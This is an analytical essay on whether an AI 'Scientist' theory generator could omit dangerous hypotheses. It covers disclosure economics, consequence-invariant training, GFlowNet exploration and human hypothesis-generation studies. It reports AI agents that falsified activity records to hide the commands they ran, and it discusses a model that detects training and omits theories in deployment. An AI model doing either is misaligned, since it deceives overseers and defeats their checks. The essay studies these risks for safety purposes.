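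The town must also know that the contractor has inspected the main. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and doesn't explore the case where the buyer can't verify how many pieces of data the salesman has. If the contractor inspects the main only half the time, and the town can't tell when, the chance of a burst given silence is about 6.3%, not 90%. An engineer who doesn't know whether the generator ever found the cracked-main theory has the same difficulty.

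A guardrail that can only block or allow creates another problem, because contractors may have no reason to report. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies settings like this, where readers choose among a few fixed actions and a sender can sometimes withhold information. Suppose the town no longer adjusts the pressure and allows a restart when the risk is below 5%. If contractors stay silent whatever the state of the main, the town puts the risk at 3.8% and allows every restart, including those with a cracked main. No contractor then gains by saying more. The sceptical arrangement, in which the town blocks silent contractors, is also stable, because those with sound or worn mains will report. The town therefore has to insist on reports from the start.

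Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data, like a person reading a short list of theories. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that every other item is no better than the worst one reported. An engineer applying this rule to two listed theories with risks of 1% and 2% would assume that every unlisted theory carries a risk of at least 2%. To estimate the overall risk, the engineer would also need to know how many theories are missing and how bad they might be. Milgrom's buyer knows the number of items and the distribution they come from.

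### When the reader does not know what could be missing

Suppose now that the town's officials know only of sound mains and worn mains, and have never heard of mains that crack under load. A contractor with a cracked main says nothing, and the officials follow Grossman's advice and assume the worst. The worst they know of is a worn main with a 2% risk, so they allow the restart, even though they have been as sceptical as they could be about the possibilities they knew.

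Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, make the same point with restaurant hygiene grades. A customer who knows that inspectors award grades from A to F can infer something from a window with no grade in it, because an A restaurant would display its grade, a B restaurant would then do the same to avoid looking worse than it is, and so on down the scale. A customer who has never heard of the grades can conclude nothing from the missing grade. The owner of a B restaurant may also prefer not to display a good grade if they expect customers with partial knowledge of the system to think that A means pass and B means fail.

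Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2021) establish this more formally in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness*. They assume cautious players, who never entirely rule out anything their opponents might reasonably do. The sender's information unravels completely when everyone is aware of all the possibilities, but unravelling can fail when the receiver is unaware of some of them.

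Someone may point out a possibility the reader has missed if they benefit from the reader learning of it. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, study a buyer who is unaware of some of the costs a supplier might have. Some suppliers gain by telling the buyer about these costs before the buyer offers a contract, and the buyer also learns something from a supplier's decision to do so. A contractor with a cracked main has no such incentive, and a contractor with a sound main gains nothing by raising the subject if the officials are already willing to allow the restart.

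A careful official might at least suspect that there are possibilities nobody in the room has thought of. Halpern and Piermont represent this suspicion with "shadow propositions", which stand in for ideas that a person suspects exist but can't describe. The official can give a shadow proposition a probability, but has no obvious way to work out how likely a burst would be if it were true. A guardrail based on the worst case would never allow a restart, because it is always possible that some unknown fault makes one disastrous.

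Unravelling therefore needs a set of possible disclosures that the reader knows in advance. For apples in a box, everyone knows the set. A formal grammar can define one for the theories it can express. The engineer's manual provides a coarser set through its chapters on instruments, valves and leaks. The engineer could require at least one theory from each chapter and block the restart if there was none about leaks. The generator could meet that requirement with a readable theory about a slow drip at a joint, which carries little risk of a burst. The engineer could see that the dangerous kind of leak was missing only if they already knew that mains can crack under load.

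## The view that training should remove the motive to omit

The third view is that a theory generator's training should not favour one outcome over another. The generator would then have no reason to leave theories out strategically, and safety would not have to depend on readers noticing gaps. The contractor with the cracked main kept quiet because the town's decision affected him. An inspector who earned the same salary whether or not the pump restarted would have had no such reason to keep quiet.

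An AI with a stake in the outcome can falsify even a readable record. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, recount how AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking challenges found a way to calculate the answers without doing the hacking. The agents assumed that an automated grader would read their activity records and reject such answers, though it checked only the answers themselves. They developed ways to make a record show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. Someone could have read all of a falsified record without finding the command the agent had actually run.

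Lu and Bengio argue that the Scientist AI's training removes the incentive to conceal information to bring about a preferred result. That would deal with motivated omissions like the contractor's. But an inspector on a fixed salary can still forget to look under the bridge, so the third view also depends on training to correct omissions that have no motive.

### Training that ignores consequences

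Bengio and colleagues call their version of this idea consequence invariance. Informally, it means that training must not reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of the effects its answers have when people use them, whether those effects are actual, predicted or desired. This applies to the training objective, the network's update rule and the choice among saved versions of the network.

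The ban also covers keeping the version whose forecasts prove most accurate in use, because a system can improve its record by making events easier to predict. LawZero's example is a footballer who forecasts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match. Training therefore uses a fixed dataset. If the waterworks later records a burst, that record can enter the dataset for another training run, but it can't alter or select the current Predictor.

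The Predictor may still forecast the effects of a restart, or even of its own answers. Only the guardrail acts on those forecasts, under rules that people wrote and can audit.

The ban would have to apply to developers as strictly as to their software. If waterworks managers complained about false alarms, and the developer kept whichever version blocked the fewest restarts, the developer would be selecting for versions that never proposed cracked mains, even though nobody had asked for that omission.

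Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition, because accurate forecasts can still steer events. In their example, a marker on a number line moves one step left or right each turn. The Predictor publishes a probability that the marker will move right, and any figure between 25% and 75% becomes the true probability. A Predictor could therefore drive the marker towards +10 using only correct forecasts, by publishing 75% whenever the marker was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above.

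The definition excludes this by relabelling the future. A permitted relabelling leaves the past unchanged and preserves all prior probabilities, as swapping left and right does here. A consequence-invariant Predictor must give the same answer to a question and to its relabelled version. If the Predictor pushes the marker right at +5, it must push it left just as hard at −5, so it can't drive the marker towards +10 from both places. The paper proves that the exact posterior has this property. A half-trained network isn't expected to have it, so the definition requires only that the training process treat a Predictor and its relabelled version alike.

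This offers less protection at the waterworks than on the number line, because relabelling can't swap a burst for no burst when the past makes one more probable than the other. A Predictor could also be invariant while returning the same number for every question. The property rules out some kinds of bias between outcomes, but it doesn't make a list of theories complete. Bengio and colleagues add that outsiders would find the training requirement hard to test, and that its exact relation to the informal ban needs more study.

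### Why an omission counts as an error

The third view relies on the training target as well as on motives. The target is the Bayesian posterior, which includes every theory, whether or not a generator has proposed it, so omitting a theory can make an answer wrong. For the pump, the posterior chance of a burst is 14.6%, so an answer of 1.3% is wrong by that standard, whatever caused the difference.

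Bengio and colleagues' definitions cover omissions by the Explainer, though the paper doesn't use that name for them. They describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, with no authority of its own about what is true. They use the same symbol, Q, for the final answer whether or not the Explainer is used. If a poor choice of statements lowers the final estimate of harm, Q differs from the posterior, just as it would after an arithmetic error.

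The paper applies the same reasoning to a harmful process hidden in the network's weights. It classifies the process's low estimates of harm as deviations from the posterior, which the training objective, J, should penalise. J measures how far a Predictor is from the posterior, and the paper requires J to be zero only when every answer matches the posterior. A generator with no stake in the outcome would therefore gain nothing by leaving out the cracked main, and J would penalise the resulting Predictor.

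The standard can also miss hazards. If the data contained nothing about cracked mains and the prior made them negligible, the posterior itself might put the risk of a burst near 1.3%, and a theory that left out the crack would hardly deviate from it. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards. They also set aside cases in which someone has chosen the data or the prior to steer the posterior.

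### What the safety theorem says

Training involves chance, since it starts from random settings and takes examples in a random order. It could therefore produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Theorem 5.26 in the 2026 paper limits the probability of this at every step of training:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Someone must first choose a harmful event, H, such as bursts at fifty waterworks in one year. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a set amount, A_safe, compared with never answering. The log-odds come from the posterior, so a Predictor can't pass by underestimating its own risk.

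The next step sorts all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their value of J. Predictors in the same band are about equally far from the posterior overall, though they may err on different questions. Some fraction of the randomly initialised Predictors in each band is dangerous before training, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions. C_bad is an upper bound on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous fraction in any band.

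Suppose one in ten million Predictors in the worst band is dangerous, and one in twenty million in another band. If training multiplies these fractions by at most 100, they are then at most one in 100,000 and one in 200,000. The overall probability of a dangerous Predictor is therefore at most one in 100,000, no matter how training divides its Predictors between the two bands.

If C_bad were ten million in this example, the bound would be 1, which every probability satisfies. The theorem requires C_bad to be finite but doesn't show that it is small. Its proof doesn't use consequence invariance, which is only a reason to expect C_bad to be small. If no training signal depends on consequences, training has no direct way to search for the dangerous Predictors in a band.

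| Statement | Standing in the 2026 argument |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The bound holds if a finite C_bad exists and training can't reach Predictors that had no chance at the start | Proved |
| J is zero only at the posterior | Required of any implementation |
| No training signal depends on consequences | Required of any implementation |
| R_shell is small for the harms of concern | Argued informally |
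| C_bad is small | Argued informally |
| The posterior's own answers are safe enough behind the guardrail | Assumed |
| The prior and the data are neutral between outcomes | Assumed |

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many errors in particular places. Bengio and colleagues give a rough illustration using a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could harm 100 users, each through 100 safety-critical replies. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000, though the theorem itself doesn't assume independence.

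Omissions are a hard case for this argument, because one missing theory can cause many errors to occur together without anything coordinating them. If a generator has never learned to propose that mains crack under load, it may understate the danger at all fifty waterworks. If each plant has a 1% chance of an error and the errors are independent, the probability of errors at all fifty is 10^−100. If the same omission causes all fifty, the probability is 1%.

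Bengio and colleagues allow for something like this in the paper's appendix. They derive a sharper bound, in which dangerous Predictors become exponentially rarer as the number of possible questions grows, but warn that this advantage can collapse if the harmful errors lie in directions that hardly change the loss and that many Predictors share.

Accidental correlations could also raise C_bad. Theories that take a lot of computation tend to get likelihoods that are too low. If theories under which actions do harm often take a lot of computation, perhaps because accidents involve several interacting faults, training will underestimate their likelihoods more than those of other theories, even without any signal about harm. The proposed check for such correlations is to test whether quantities that training uses, such as gradients, predict which Predictors in a band are dangerous.

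Nobody can calculate R_shell or C_bad directly. Researchers could search a narrow band for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not establish it, because dangerous Predictors might lie in places they hadn't searched.

### Whether training can detect a missing theory

By definition, J is positive whenever an omission moves the Predictor's answers away from the posterior. But computers can't calculate the posterior, so a working system has to train on something they can calculate. The method that Bengio and colleagues discussed most in 2025 is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a neural network that builds an object step by step, such as a theory one symbol at a time. It is trained to produce each object with a probability proportional to a given reward. For theories, the reward is prior times likelihood, so a perfectly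 trained GFlowNet samples from the posterior.

GFlowNet training has an advantage over ordinary reward maximisation, which could produce a generator that proposes the cold sensor (theory A) every time. A GFlowNet that has also tried the stuck valve (theory B) incurs a loss until it proposes both theories in the right proportion.

Trajectory balance is one way to measure that loss. A trajectory is the sequence of steps that builds an object. Let P(x) be the probability that the generator builds theory x, found by multiplying the probabilities of the steps, and let R(x) be the theory's reward. The network also learns a single number, Z, called the normalizer. When there is only one way to build each theory, as when the network writes text from left to right, the loss is

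loss on x = (log Z + log P(x) − log R(x))²

(If several routes lead to the same theory, the formula has another term for the probabilities of the steps in reverse.) The loss on x is zero when Z × P(x) = R(x). If that holds for every theory, summing both sides over all theories shows that Z equals the total reward, because the probabilities sum to 1. Each P(x) is then the theory's reward divided by the total reward, which is its posterior probability.

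For the pump, one can scale the rewards of A, B and the cracked main (theory C) to 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, so that the correct Z is 1. Suppose the generator only ever samples A and B, and training calculates the loss only on those samples. Zero loss then requires

Z × P(A) = 0.60

Z × P(B) = 0.25

P(A) + P(B) = 1

Adding the first two equations gives Z = 0.85. The generator proposes A with probability 0.60 ÷ 0.85, or about 71%, and B with probability 29%. Its loss is zero on everything it samples, so training makes no further corrections and the generator still never samples C.

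The figure of 0.85 looks suspicious only because the scaling already used the correct total. With the original products, Z would be 1.70, which would look normal to anyone who didn't know about C.

The samples of A and B can't determine how much probability C should have. If the generator gives C a probability of e and keeps A and B in the ratio 12 to 5, then Z = 0.85 ÷ (1 − e) makes the loss on both A and B zero, whatever the value of e.

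| Probability the generator gives C | Z | Loss on A and B | Loss on C if training tries it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.85 | 0 | 146 |
| 5% | 0.89 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 15% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.70 | 0 | 3.0 |

Only the third row is correct, and training can't reveal this unless C is sampled. A typical network gives every possible sentence at least a tiny probability, so the first row is more realistic than a probability of exactly zero. A generator in the first row would have about a one in ten chance of producing C in 100,000 samples. If it did, the loss of 146 would push it strongly in the right direction. If it didn't, its training record would look the same as that of a generator with nothing to learn.

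Bengio and colleagues are right that a GFlowNet with zero loss gives theories exactly the correct probabilities, provided the loss is zero for every theory. Zero loss on the generator's own samples is much weaker evidence. It shows that the probabilities of A and B are in the correct ratio, which an auditor could already have worked out from their priors and likelihoods.

This derivation is consistent with Theorem 5.26. If J covers every theory and question, the generator that omits C has a positive J and falls in one of the theorem's bands. But engineers who measured only the loss on the generator's own samples would see a loss of zero. The 2026 paper specifies what J must achieve but doesn't give an objective that achieves it. An actual design will have to show that its measured loss can rise when a theory is missing.

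### Reaching theories the generator has not tried

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which they call the exploration challenge. They say that training can miss a whole mode, meaning a region of theory space that contains good theories.

One reply is to train on theories the generator wouldn't propose. Trajectory balance allows this because engineers can calculate the loss on any theory. Suppose they replace one sample in ten with a random string of symbols. If C takes 20 bits to write down, a random string of that length has about a one in a million chance of being C, so C should appear about once in ten million samples. If C takes 40 bits, enough for only five letters of plain text, it would appear about once in eleven trillion.

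Blind exploration therefore won't work for any but the shortest theories. Bengio and colleagues propose concentrating training where the network's current approximation is poor, and using patterns in the theories it has found to guess where others might be. For example, a generator that had learned about cracks in gas pipes might well produce a theory about cracks in a water main. This approach should work best for theories that resemble familiar ones. It helps less with a new kind of mechanism, because there may be nothing to indicate that the network's approximation is poor there.

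Adding known theories is more dependable where people have them. If an engineer supplies C to the generator in the table's first row, that one example is enough to expose the omission as a loss of 146, and training can then raise C's probability towards 15%. But this still depends on someone already knowing that mains can crack, and the third view was meant to avoid that dependence.

The third reply is that more computation would help. Bengio and colleagues point out that a GFlowNet can train on theories it generates itself, so the amount of human data doesn't limit it the way it limits a system that imitates people. A larger network may also generalise better, and a longer run will try more theories. How much this helps depends on which theories the extra samples cover, since ten times as many samples of A and B would not improve the generator.

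Researchers also have limited experience with these methods. As of 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, researchers had tried them only on domain-specific theories short enough for networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems to generate.

### Criticisms and evidence so far

Critics of the Scientist AI have questioned whether a generator without rewards for outcomes would lack goals. They argue that a powerful generator will probably form hypotheses about itself, and that errors in its picture of the world could have much the same effect as persistent goals. In the example of the fifty waterworks, a generator that had never learned about cracks would favour restarts at every plant as reliably as one that had restarts as a goal.

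Defenders reply that agency is a matter of degree, and that training that scores a system's answers directly selects much less for steering the world than training that rewards results achieved over months or years. This seems right for two systems that use the same amount of computation. The advantage could shrink if scoring answers directly needed far more computation to reach the same ability, and nobody has measured whether it would.

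Some critics also doubt how much a generator can learn about causes from a fixed dataset. Observations alone often can't show which of two things causes the other, and scientists usually settle such questions by intervening. These critics infer that a system that never acts would mostly collect causal claims that people have already made, and so would inherit their omissions. Others answer that such a system could still learn a lot about causes from modest assumptions, such as that causes come before their effects and that people mostly use causal language correctly.

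The 2025 design's own answer is to suggest experiments for people to carry out, favouring those predicted to reduce uncertainty most among its theories. This would help people choose between theories already on the list. If the list contained only the sensor and the valve, the most informative experiment might be to fit a second sensor, which would reveal little about the pipe. An experiment could still show that a theory was missing if its result fitted neither of those listed.

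No experiment has yet tested these arguments on the system itself. The only experimental paper on LawZero's *Research* page, by Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, tests ordinary language models and dates from April 2026, before the July version of the safety argument. The researchers switched off parts of the models' internal activity, or added random noise to it, while the models processed a chosen sentence. All the models, which had 8 to 32 billion parameters, could easily identify which sentence the researchers had disturbed.

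That experiment bears on how far anyone can trust behaviour during training, though it doesn't measure omissions. Developers sometimes switch off parts of a network's activity during training and sometimes add noise when the network is in use, so Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues discuss whether a model could detect from such disturbances that it was in training. A generator that could might propose cracked mains in training and leave them out at the waterworks, and its training loss would not show the difference.

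Lu and Bengio, writing in September, report no experiments with the Predictor. They recommend surrounding it with partly independent checks, including other supervisory models, conventional software controls and human review, so even Bengio, who leads LawZero, doesn't propose to rely on disinterested training alone. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026.

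## How well people notice missing possibilities

Lu and Bengio recommend human review as one check, but reviewers can correct an omission only if they notice it. Psychologists have tested how well people notice gaps in much simpler lists, such as lists of reasons a car won't start.

### A diagram with missing branches

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published the best-known of these tests in 1978 and described it again in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). They showed college students a fault tree, a diagram of a failure's possible causes. One group saw the full tree, which had six main branches and a seventh category for all other problems. Two other groups saw trees missing three of the six branches. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 car-starting failures each category caused. The instructions warned all the students that the named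 categories were probably incomplete.

Anyone who allowed fully for the missing branches would have moved their share to "all other problems". The table gives each group's average estimates.

| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29 students) | Second pruned tree (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
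| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| "All other problems" if students had moved the full share | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The branches missing from the first pruned tree accounted for 39 percentage points in the full tree, but "all other problems" was only about 6 points higher in the pruned tree than in the full one. For the second pruned tree, the missing branches accounted for 53 points, and "all other problems" was about 15 points higher.

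The first group's answers nearly match simple rescaling. Deleting the starting system, ignition and mischief from the full-tree column and scaling the rest up to 100% gives 43% for the battery, 32% for fuel, 12% for the engine and 13% for other problems. The students' averages were 43%, 31%, 12% and 14%. The estimator at the waterworks made the same calculation when the generator never proposed a cracked main. The second group did slightly better, giving 23% to other problems where rescaling would give 17%.

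A second study produced the same pattern. People who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower overall chance of a starting failure than people who saw the full tree. This error is worse for a guardrail than misjudging how often batteries fail, because a guardrail depends on the total risk, and a person who is wrong about batteries may still get the total right.

The 47% and 61% in the last row come from other students' opinions, and nobody checked them against repair records. If the students who saw the full tree also gave too little to "all other problems", the correct figures would be higher.

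### Experienced mechanics

The researchers repeated the study with professional car mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen of them saw the full tree and attributed a combined 44% of failures to "all other problems" and the three branches missing from the first pruned tree. Sixteen others saw that pruned tree and attributed 21.5% to "all other problems", less than half of what they should have.

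Slovic and colleagues concluded that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people, but their figures suggest a somewhat larger difference. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree. The groups were too small to measure this difference precisely, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found one in the same direction. People who knew more about a subject were more accurate and less biased by a pruned tree, although they still didn't adjust fully.

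A difference of this size could matter at the waterworks. Suppose an engineer who reads about the sensor and the valve should leave a 15% probability for other causes, and assumes that any other cause would have a 90% chance of bursting the main. If the engineer leaves only 41% of that 15%, as the mechanics did, the estimated chance of a burst is 6.7%, and the guardrail with a 5% threshold blocks the restart. If the engineer leaves 16% of it, as the students did, the estimate is 3.4% and the restart goes ahead. An engineer who assumed that unnamed faults were as likely to burst the main as the named ones would get about 1.3% in both cases.

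Readers of new scientific theories may not have the mechanics' advantage of experience. The faults the researchers removed were ordinary ones that a working mechanic repairs regularly, whereas someone reading an AI system's theories about a poorly understood disease has few past cases to draw on. They may have weeks to study the list and colleagues to argue with, which should help, but time and expertise don't guarantee that anyone thinks of the right possibility. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the DC-10 airliner, which failed on several early flights because its designers hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems.

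### Why people give too little to other causes

Psychologists disagreed about why readers of pruned fault trees assigned so little probability to "all other problems". *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested availability, ambiguity and credibility as explanations.

Availability means that people judge a cause to be rare if it doesn't come easily to mind, and unlisted causes often don't. Ambiguity means that the categories have unclear boundaries, so a reader may count a faulty ignition system as a battery problem. Hirt and Castellan had proposed a similar explanation in 1988, that people redefine the remaining categories to include some of the missing faults. Credibility means that readers trust whoever drew the diagram to have included the important causes. To separate the three explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the diagram's cover story was,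 and separately recorded which causes people could think of.

These explanations have different implications for readable theories. A student who counts ignition faults under "battery" hasn't forgotten them, and a format with exact definitions, such as logic, would prevent the confusion, but it wouldn't help a student who never thought of the ignition. If the explanation is credibility, readers are trusting whoever wrote the list, which is reasonable when the writer is honest and careful but not when a generator leaves theories out strategically.

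Experiments at the University of Oklahoma provide good evidence that availability is at least part of the answer. *Hypothesis Generation* (Gettys, Manning and colleagues, 1980) reviews three years of this work. In one task, participants saw which courses a student had taken and judged what the student's main subject might be. The researchers could calculate the correct probabilities from 166,858 enrolment records, an objective standard that the fault-tree study lacked.

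Participants estimated the probabilities of three named university subjects and a catch-all, the hypothesis that the true subject was none of these. Most overestimated the probabilities of the named subjects, and their estimates were only weakly related to the correct ones. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers asked one group to think of subjects that belonged in the catch-all and showed another group some examples. Both groups then overestimated the named subjects by less. Ambiguity probably doesn't explain the errors, because a university's subjects have names and official requirements.

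People who produced the named subjects themselves were even more overconfident than people who received them from the researchers. Gettys and colleagues suggest that the first group had used up most of their ideas on the list and had few left for the catch-all. If so, a reviewer may judge a list's completeness better than its author.

### How wording changes a probability

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more general account of these effects in *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994). In standard probability theory, an event has the same probability however anyone describes it. In support theory, people judge descriptions. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability of description A against description B is

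P(A rather than B) = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

Unpacking a description means naming some of the possibilities it covers. Support theory predicts that this tends to increase the description's support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes those possibilities more prominent.

Suppose an engineer's support for the sensor is 12, for the valve 5 and for "some other cause" 1. The engineer gives other causes a probability of 1 ÷ 18, or about 6%. A colleague then rewords the last item as "a cracked main, a worn pump or some other cause", and these have support of 2, 1 and 1. The probability of other causes rises to 4 ÷ 21, or about 19%, although the engineer has learned nothing new about the pump.

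Unpacking the other side has the opposite effect, so a generator could mislead readers without omitting anything. It could split the cold-sensor theory into a frozen sensor, a badly wired sensor and a dirty sensor, all plausible and harmless. Readers would probably then give the sensor more probability in total and a cracked main less, even if the crack were on the list. An estimator that calculated the posterior correctly would avoid this mistake if it treated the three versions as parts of the original theory.

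A longer list of dangers may also make readers too cautious. Slovic and colleagues describe an engineer who explains why each way radioactivity might escape from a nuclear waste store is improbable. The audience may become more worried, because they hadn't realised that so many things could go wrong. Students who saw the full car diagram attributed about 47% of failures to causes other than the battery, fuel system and engine, compared with 14% for students who saw the first pruned version, but that alone doesn't show that 47% was right.

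The prediction doesn't hold for every kind of example. In an experiment by Wisniewski and colleagues, naming an untypical example lowered the judged probability of the whole category. They suggest that people understand a category through its typical members, so an odd example may draw attention away from the likely ones. An engineer might therefore worry less about "any other cause, such as a burrowing animal" than about "any other cause".

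*From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) found that unpacking a description into its parts significantly raised people's estimates of carbon dioxide emissions from travel, but had no direct effect on switching from planes to trains. At the waterworks, a reviewer's higher estimate would matter if it were used in a guardrail with a fixed threshold. It might matter less if the reviewer could decide about the restart without such a guardrail.

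### How many explanations people think of

People who sense that a list is incomplete still have to work out what is missing. In an early Oklahoma experiment, researchers chose the three most plausible hypotheses for each problem and checked whether participants thought of them. 19.9% thought of all three, half thought of at least two, and 92% thought of at least one.

Tom Mehle, a member of the Oklahoma group, gave written descriptions of faulty cars to mechanics from the university's motor pool and to students who said they knew something about cars. Both groups thought aloud while suggesting causes. The mechanics suggested 3.36 causes per problem on average, and the students 3.43. Together, the participants listed 17.8 logically possible causes per problem, and Mehle estimated that the true number was about 21.5. The average participant therefore found fewer than one in five of the possible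 causes.

They also greatly overestimated how complete their lists were. When Mehle treated everyone's probability estimates as correct and applied them to the combined list, the probabilities added up to 5.04 instead of 1.

Mehle couldn't compare the quality of the two groups' suggestions, so the mechanics' short lists may have been better. A mechanic who names the three most common causes of a fault will usually fix the car. But a short list of common causes is likely to leave out an unlikely fault with severe consequences, such as the cracked main.

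Another Oklahoma experiment compared students with professional advisers who helped them plan their courses. Using the enrolment records, the researchers calculated the probability that each person's list contained the student's true subject. The average was 47.7% for the students and 50.6% for the advisers, so professional experience improved completeness only slightly in this task. A list of every subject with a probability of at least 2% would have scored 88.9%.

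How people search may explain why their lists are so short. In earlier work by Charles Gettys and Stanley Fisher, people looked for new hypotheses mostly when fresh evidence contradicted the ones they had. They tended to add a hypothesis only if it was a close rival to the leading ones, and didn't try to cover every possibility. At the waterworks, the sensor and the valve both fit the pressure record, so nothing would prompt a search for other causes. Even if the cracked main came to mind, its posterior of 15% might seem too far behind the sensor's 60% to be worth adding.

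People check hypotheses much faster than they find them. In one of the Oklahoma experiments, each extra piece of evidence added about 1.8 seconds when participants generated a hypothesis, but only 0.7 seconds when they checked one suggested by someone else. These were quick judgements about simple facts, and a scientist may need months to check a serious theory. Still, the difference is relevant because a readable format mostly helps people check theories rather than find missing ones.

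### How a list directs the search

A person reviewing an AI system's theories starts with hypotheses they didn't come up with, and these can influence what they think of next. The Oklahoma researchers tested this with puzzles about an unknown place called area X. In one puzzle, area X had unusual smells, was open only during business hours, and people spent only a short time there.

Some participants first learned that a bakery would fit these three facts, while others learned that a rubbish dump would. The first group tended to add places such as restaurants and flower shops. The second was more likely to suggest chemical plants, sewage works and public toilets. The different examples gave the two groups different ideas of what kind of place to look for.

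The effect was strongest when the example suggested an interpretation people seldom reached on their own. They then named many more places of that kind and fewer of the obvious kind. Similarly, an engineer who has just read about a faulty sensor and a sticking valve may look for other equipment that could malfunction, and think of a pressure regulator before a crack in the pipe. The list would already be directing the engineer's attention away from the crack, so the generator wouldn't have to hide it very carefully.

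Readable theories may prompt fewer useful questions about what is missing than hoped, because many of the questions readers ask may be about theories similar to the ones they have read.

### How people respond to silence

Reviewers can also protect themselves without thinking of the missing theory by treating silence as bad news, as Grossman's buyers do. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested whether people are that sceptical in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021).

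In their laboratory game, one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it or say nothing, but couldn't lie. The other player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more the closer the guess was, and the first player earned more the higher it was. If unravelling worked, only players with a 1 would stay silent.

Players tended to reveal high numbers and withhold low ones. They had good reason to do so, since on average they predicted the guesses accurately, and many guessers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback. If players withheld only 1s and 2s, and did so equally often, the right guess after a silence would be 1.5, and guessing the usual average of 3 would be far too high.

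The game was easier than reviewing theories in one important way because the guessers knew that a number existed and what values it could take. But a professional reviewer may be better trained to be suspicious than a volunteer in a short experiment.

Feedback would be hard to provide at the waterworks, because the engineer would need to learn after each decision what the generator had left out. A restart that goes well doesn't show that the list was complete, since a cracked main survives one restart in ten. People can also draw the wrong lesson from experience with rare hazards. Slovic and colleagues cite the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains seemed to assume that no flood could be worse than those they had recently experienced.

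### Prompts and aids that helped

Several simple changes helped people in these experiments, either by making them less overconfident or by changing which possibilities they considered.

One way to help people notice missing possibilities is to ask them what they don't know before asking how confident they are. *Known Unknowns* (Sloman, 2015) reports experiments in which people answered trivia questions with two possible answers and judged the probability that they were right. Those who thought more about unknowns were less overconfident. In two further studies, asking participants to list unknowns first reduced overconfidence substantially. An engineer could do this by writing "we have not inspected the pipe" before reading the estimated risk. The note would show where someone should look, even though it doesn't mention a crack.

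In the area X puzzles, the researchers asked some participants for a hypothesis that fitted the facts for a different reason from the one they had been given. Among those who produced one, the influence of the original example almost disappeared. They thought of more places of the less obvious kind but fewer of the obvious kind, as if they were willing to suggest only a limited number. A reviewer could similarly ask, "What would explain these pressure drops if all the equipment were working?" The answer is fairly likely to involve the pipe.

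Using several reviewers also helps, especially if they work separately first. In another experiment with university subjects, the average probability that a list contained the true subject was 33.5% for individuals and 42.7% for groups of four who worked together. When the researchers combined the lists of four people who had worked alone, the probability was 54%. Discussion made the groups' lists less complete, and a group of four did about as well as the combined lists of 1.8 people. The benefit of adding people usually levelled off at between fifteen and twenty. Four engineers should therefore write down their own explanations before they meet, and preferably before they see the generator's.

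Choosing the right reviewers might help a little. Scores on a test that asks people to think of unusual uses for household objects, such as a coat hanger, correlated at 0.51 with how well they generated hypotheses. Academic achievement and general intelligence were only weakly related to this ability. But people who scored high on both skills the researchers linked to it still produced only 3.6 good hypotheses per problem, out of at least 26.

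The Oklahoma group also built a computerised memory aid. They asked people to suggest subjects for each course separately and stored the combined answers. When a participant had finished a list, the computer displayed subjects linked to enough of the student's courses, and the participant could add any that seemed plausible. The group designed the aid on the assumption that people can often recognise a good hypothesis they failed to recall.

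The aid raised the average probability that the list contained the true subject from 47.7% to 57% for students and from 50.6% to 60.3% for professional advisers. Both groups did better with the aid than the advisers did without it, but they still fell well short of the possible 88.9%. All participants had instructions to ignore subjects with a probability below 2%. That is sensible for guessing a student's major, but a safety reviewer who did the same could discard a rare fault that would burst the main.

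## Reviewing a machine's list, with and without machine help

A reviewer who overlooks the cracked main might have overlooked it without a list too. Finding out whether the generator's omission made the oversight more likely requires comparing people who saw a machine's output with people who judged the same cases unaided. Researchers have made that comparison with mammograms (breast X-rays), on which computers have marked suspicious areas for human readers for more than twenty years.

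### Cancers that the computer left unmarked

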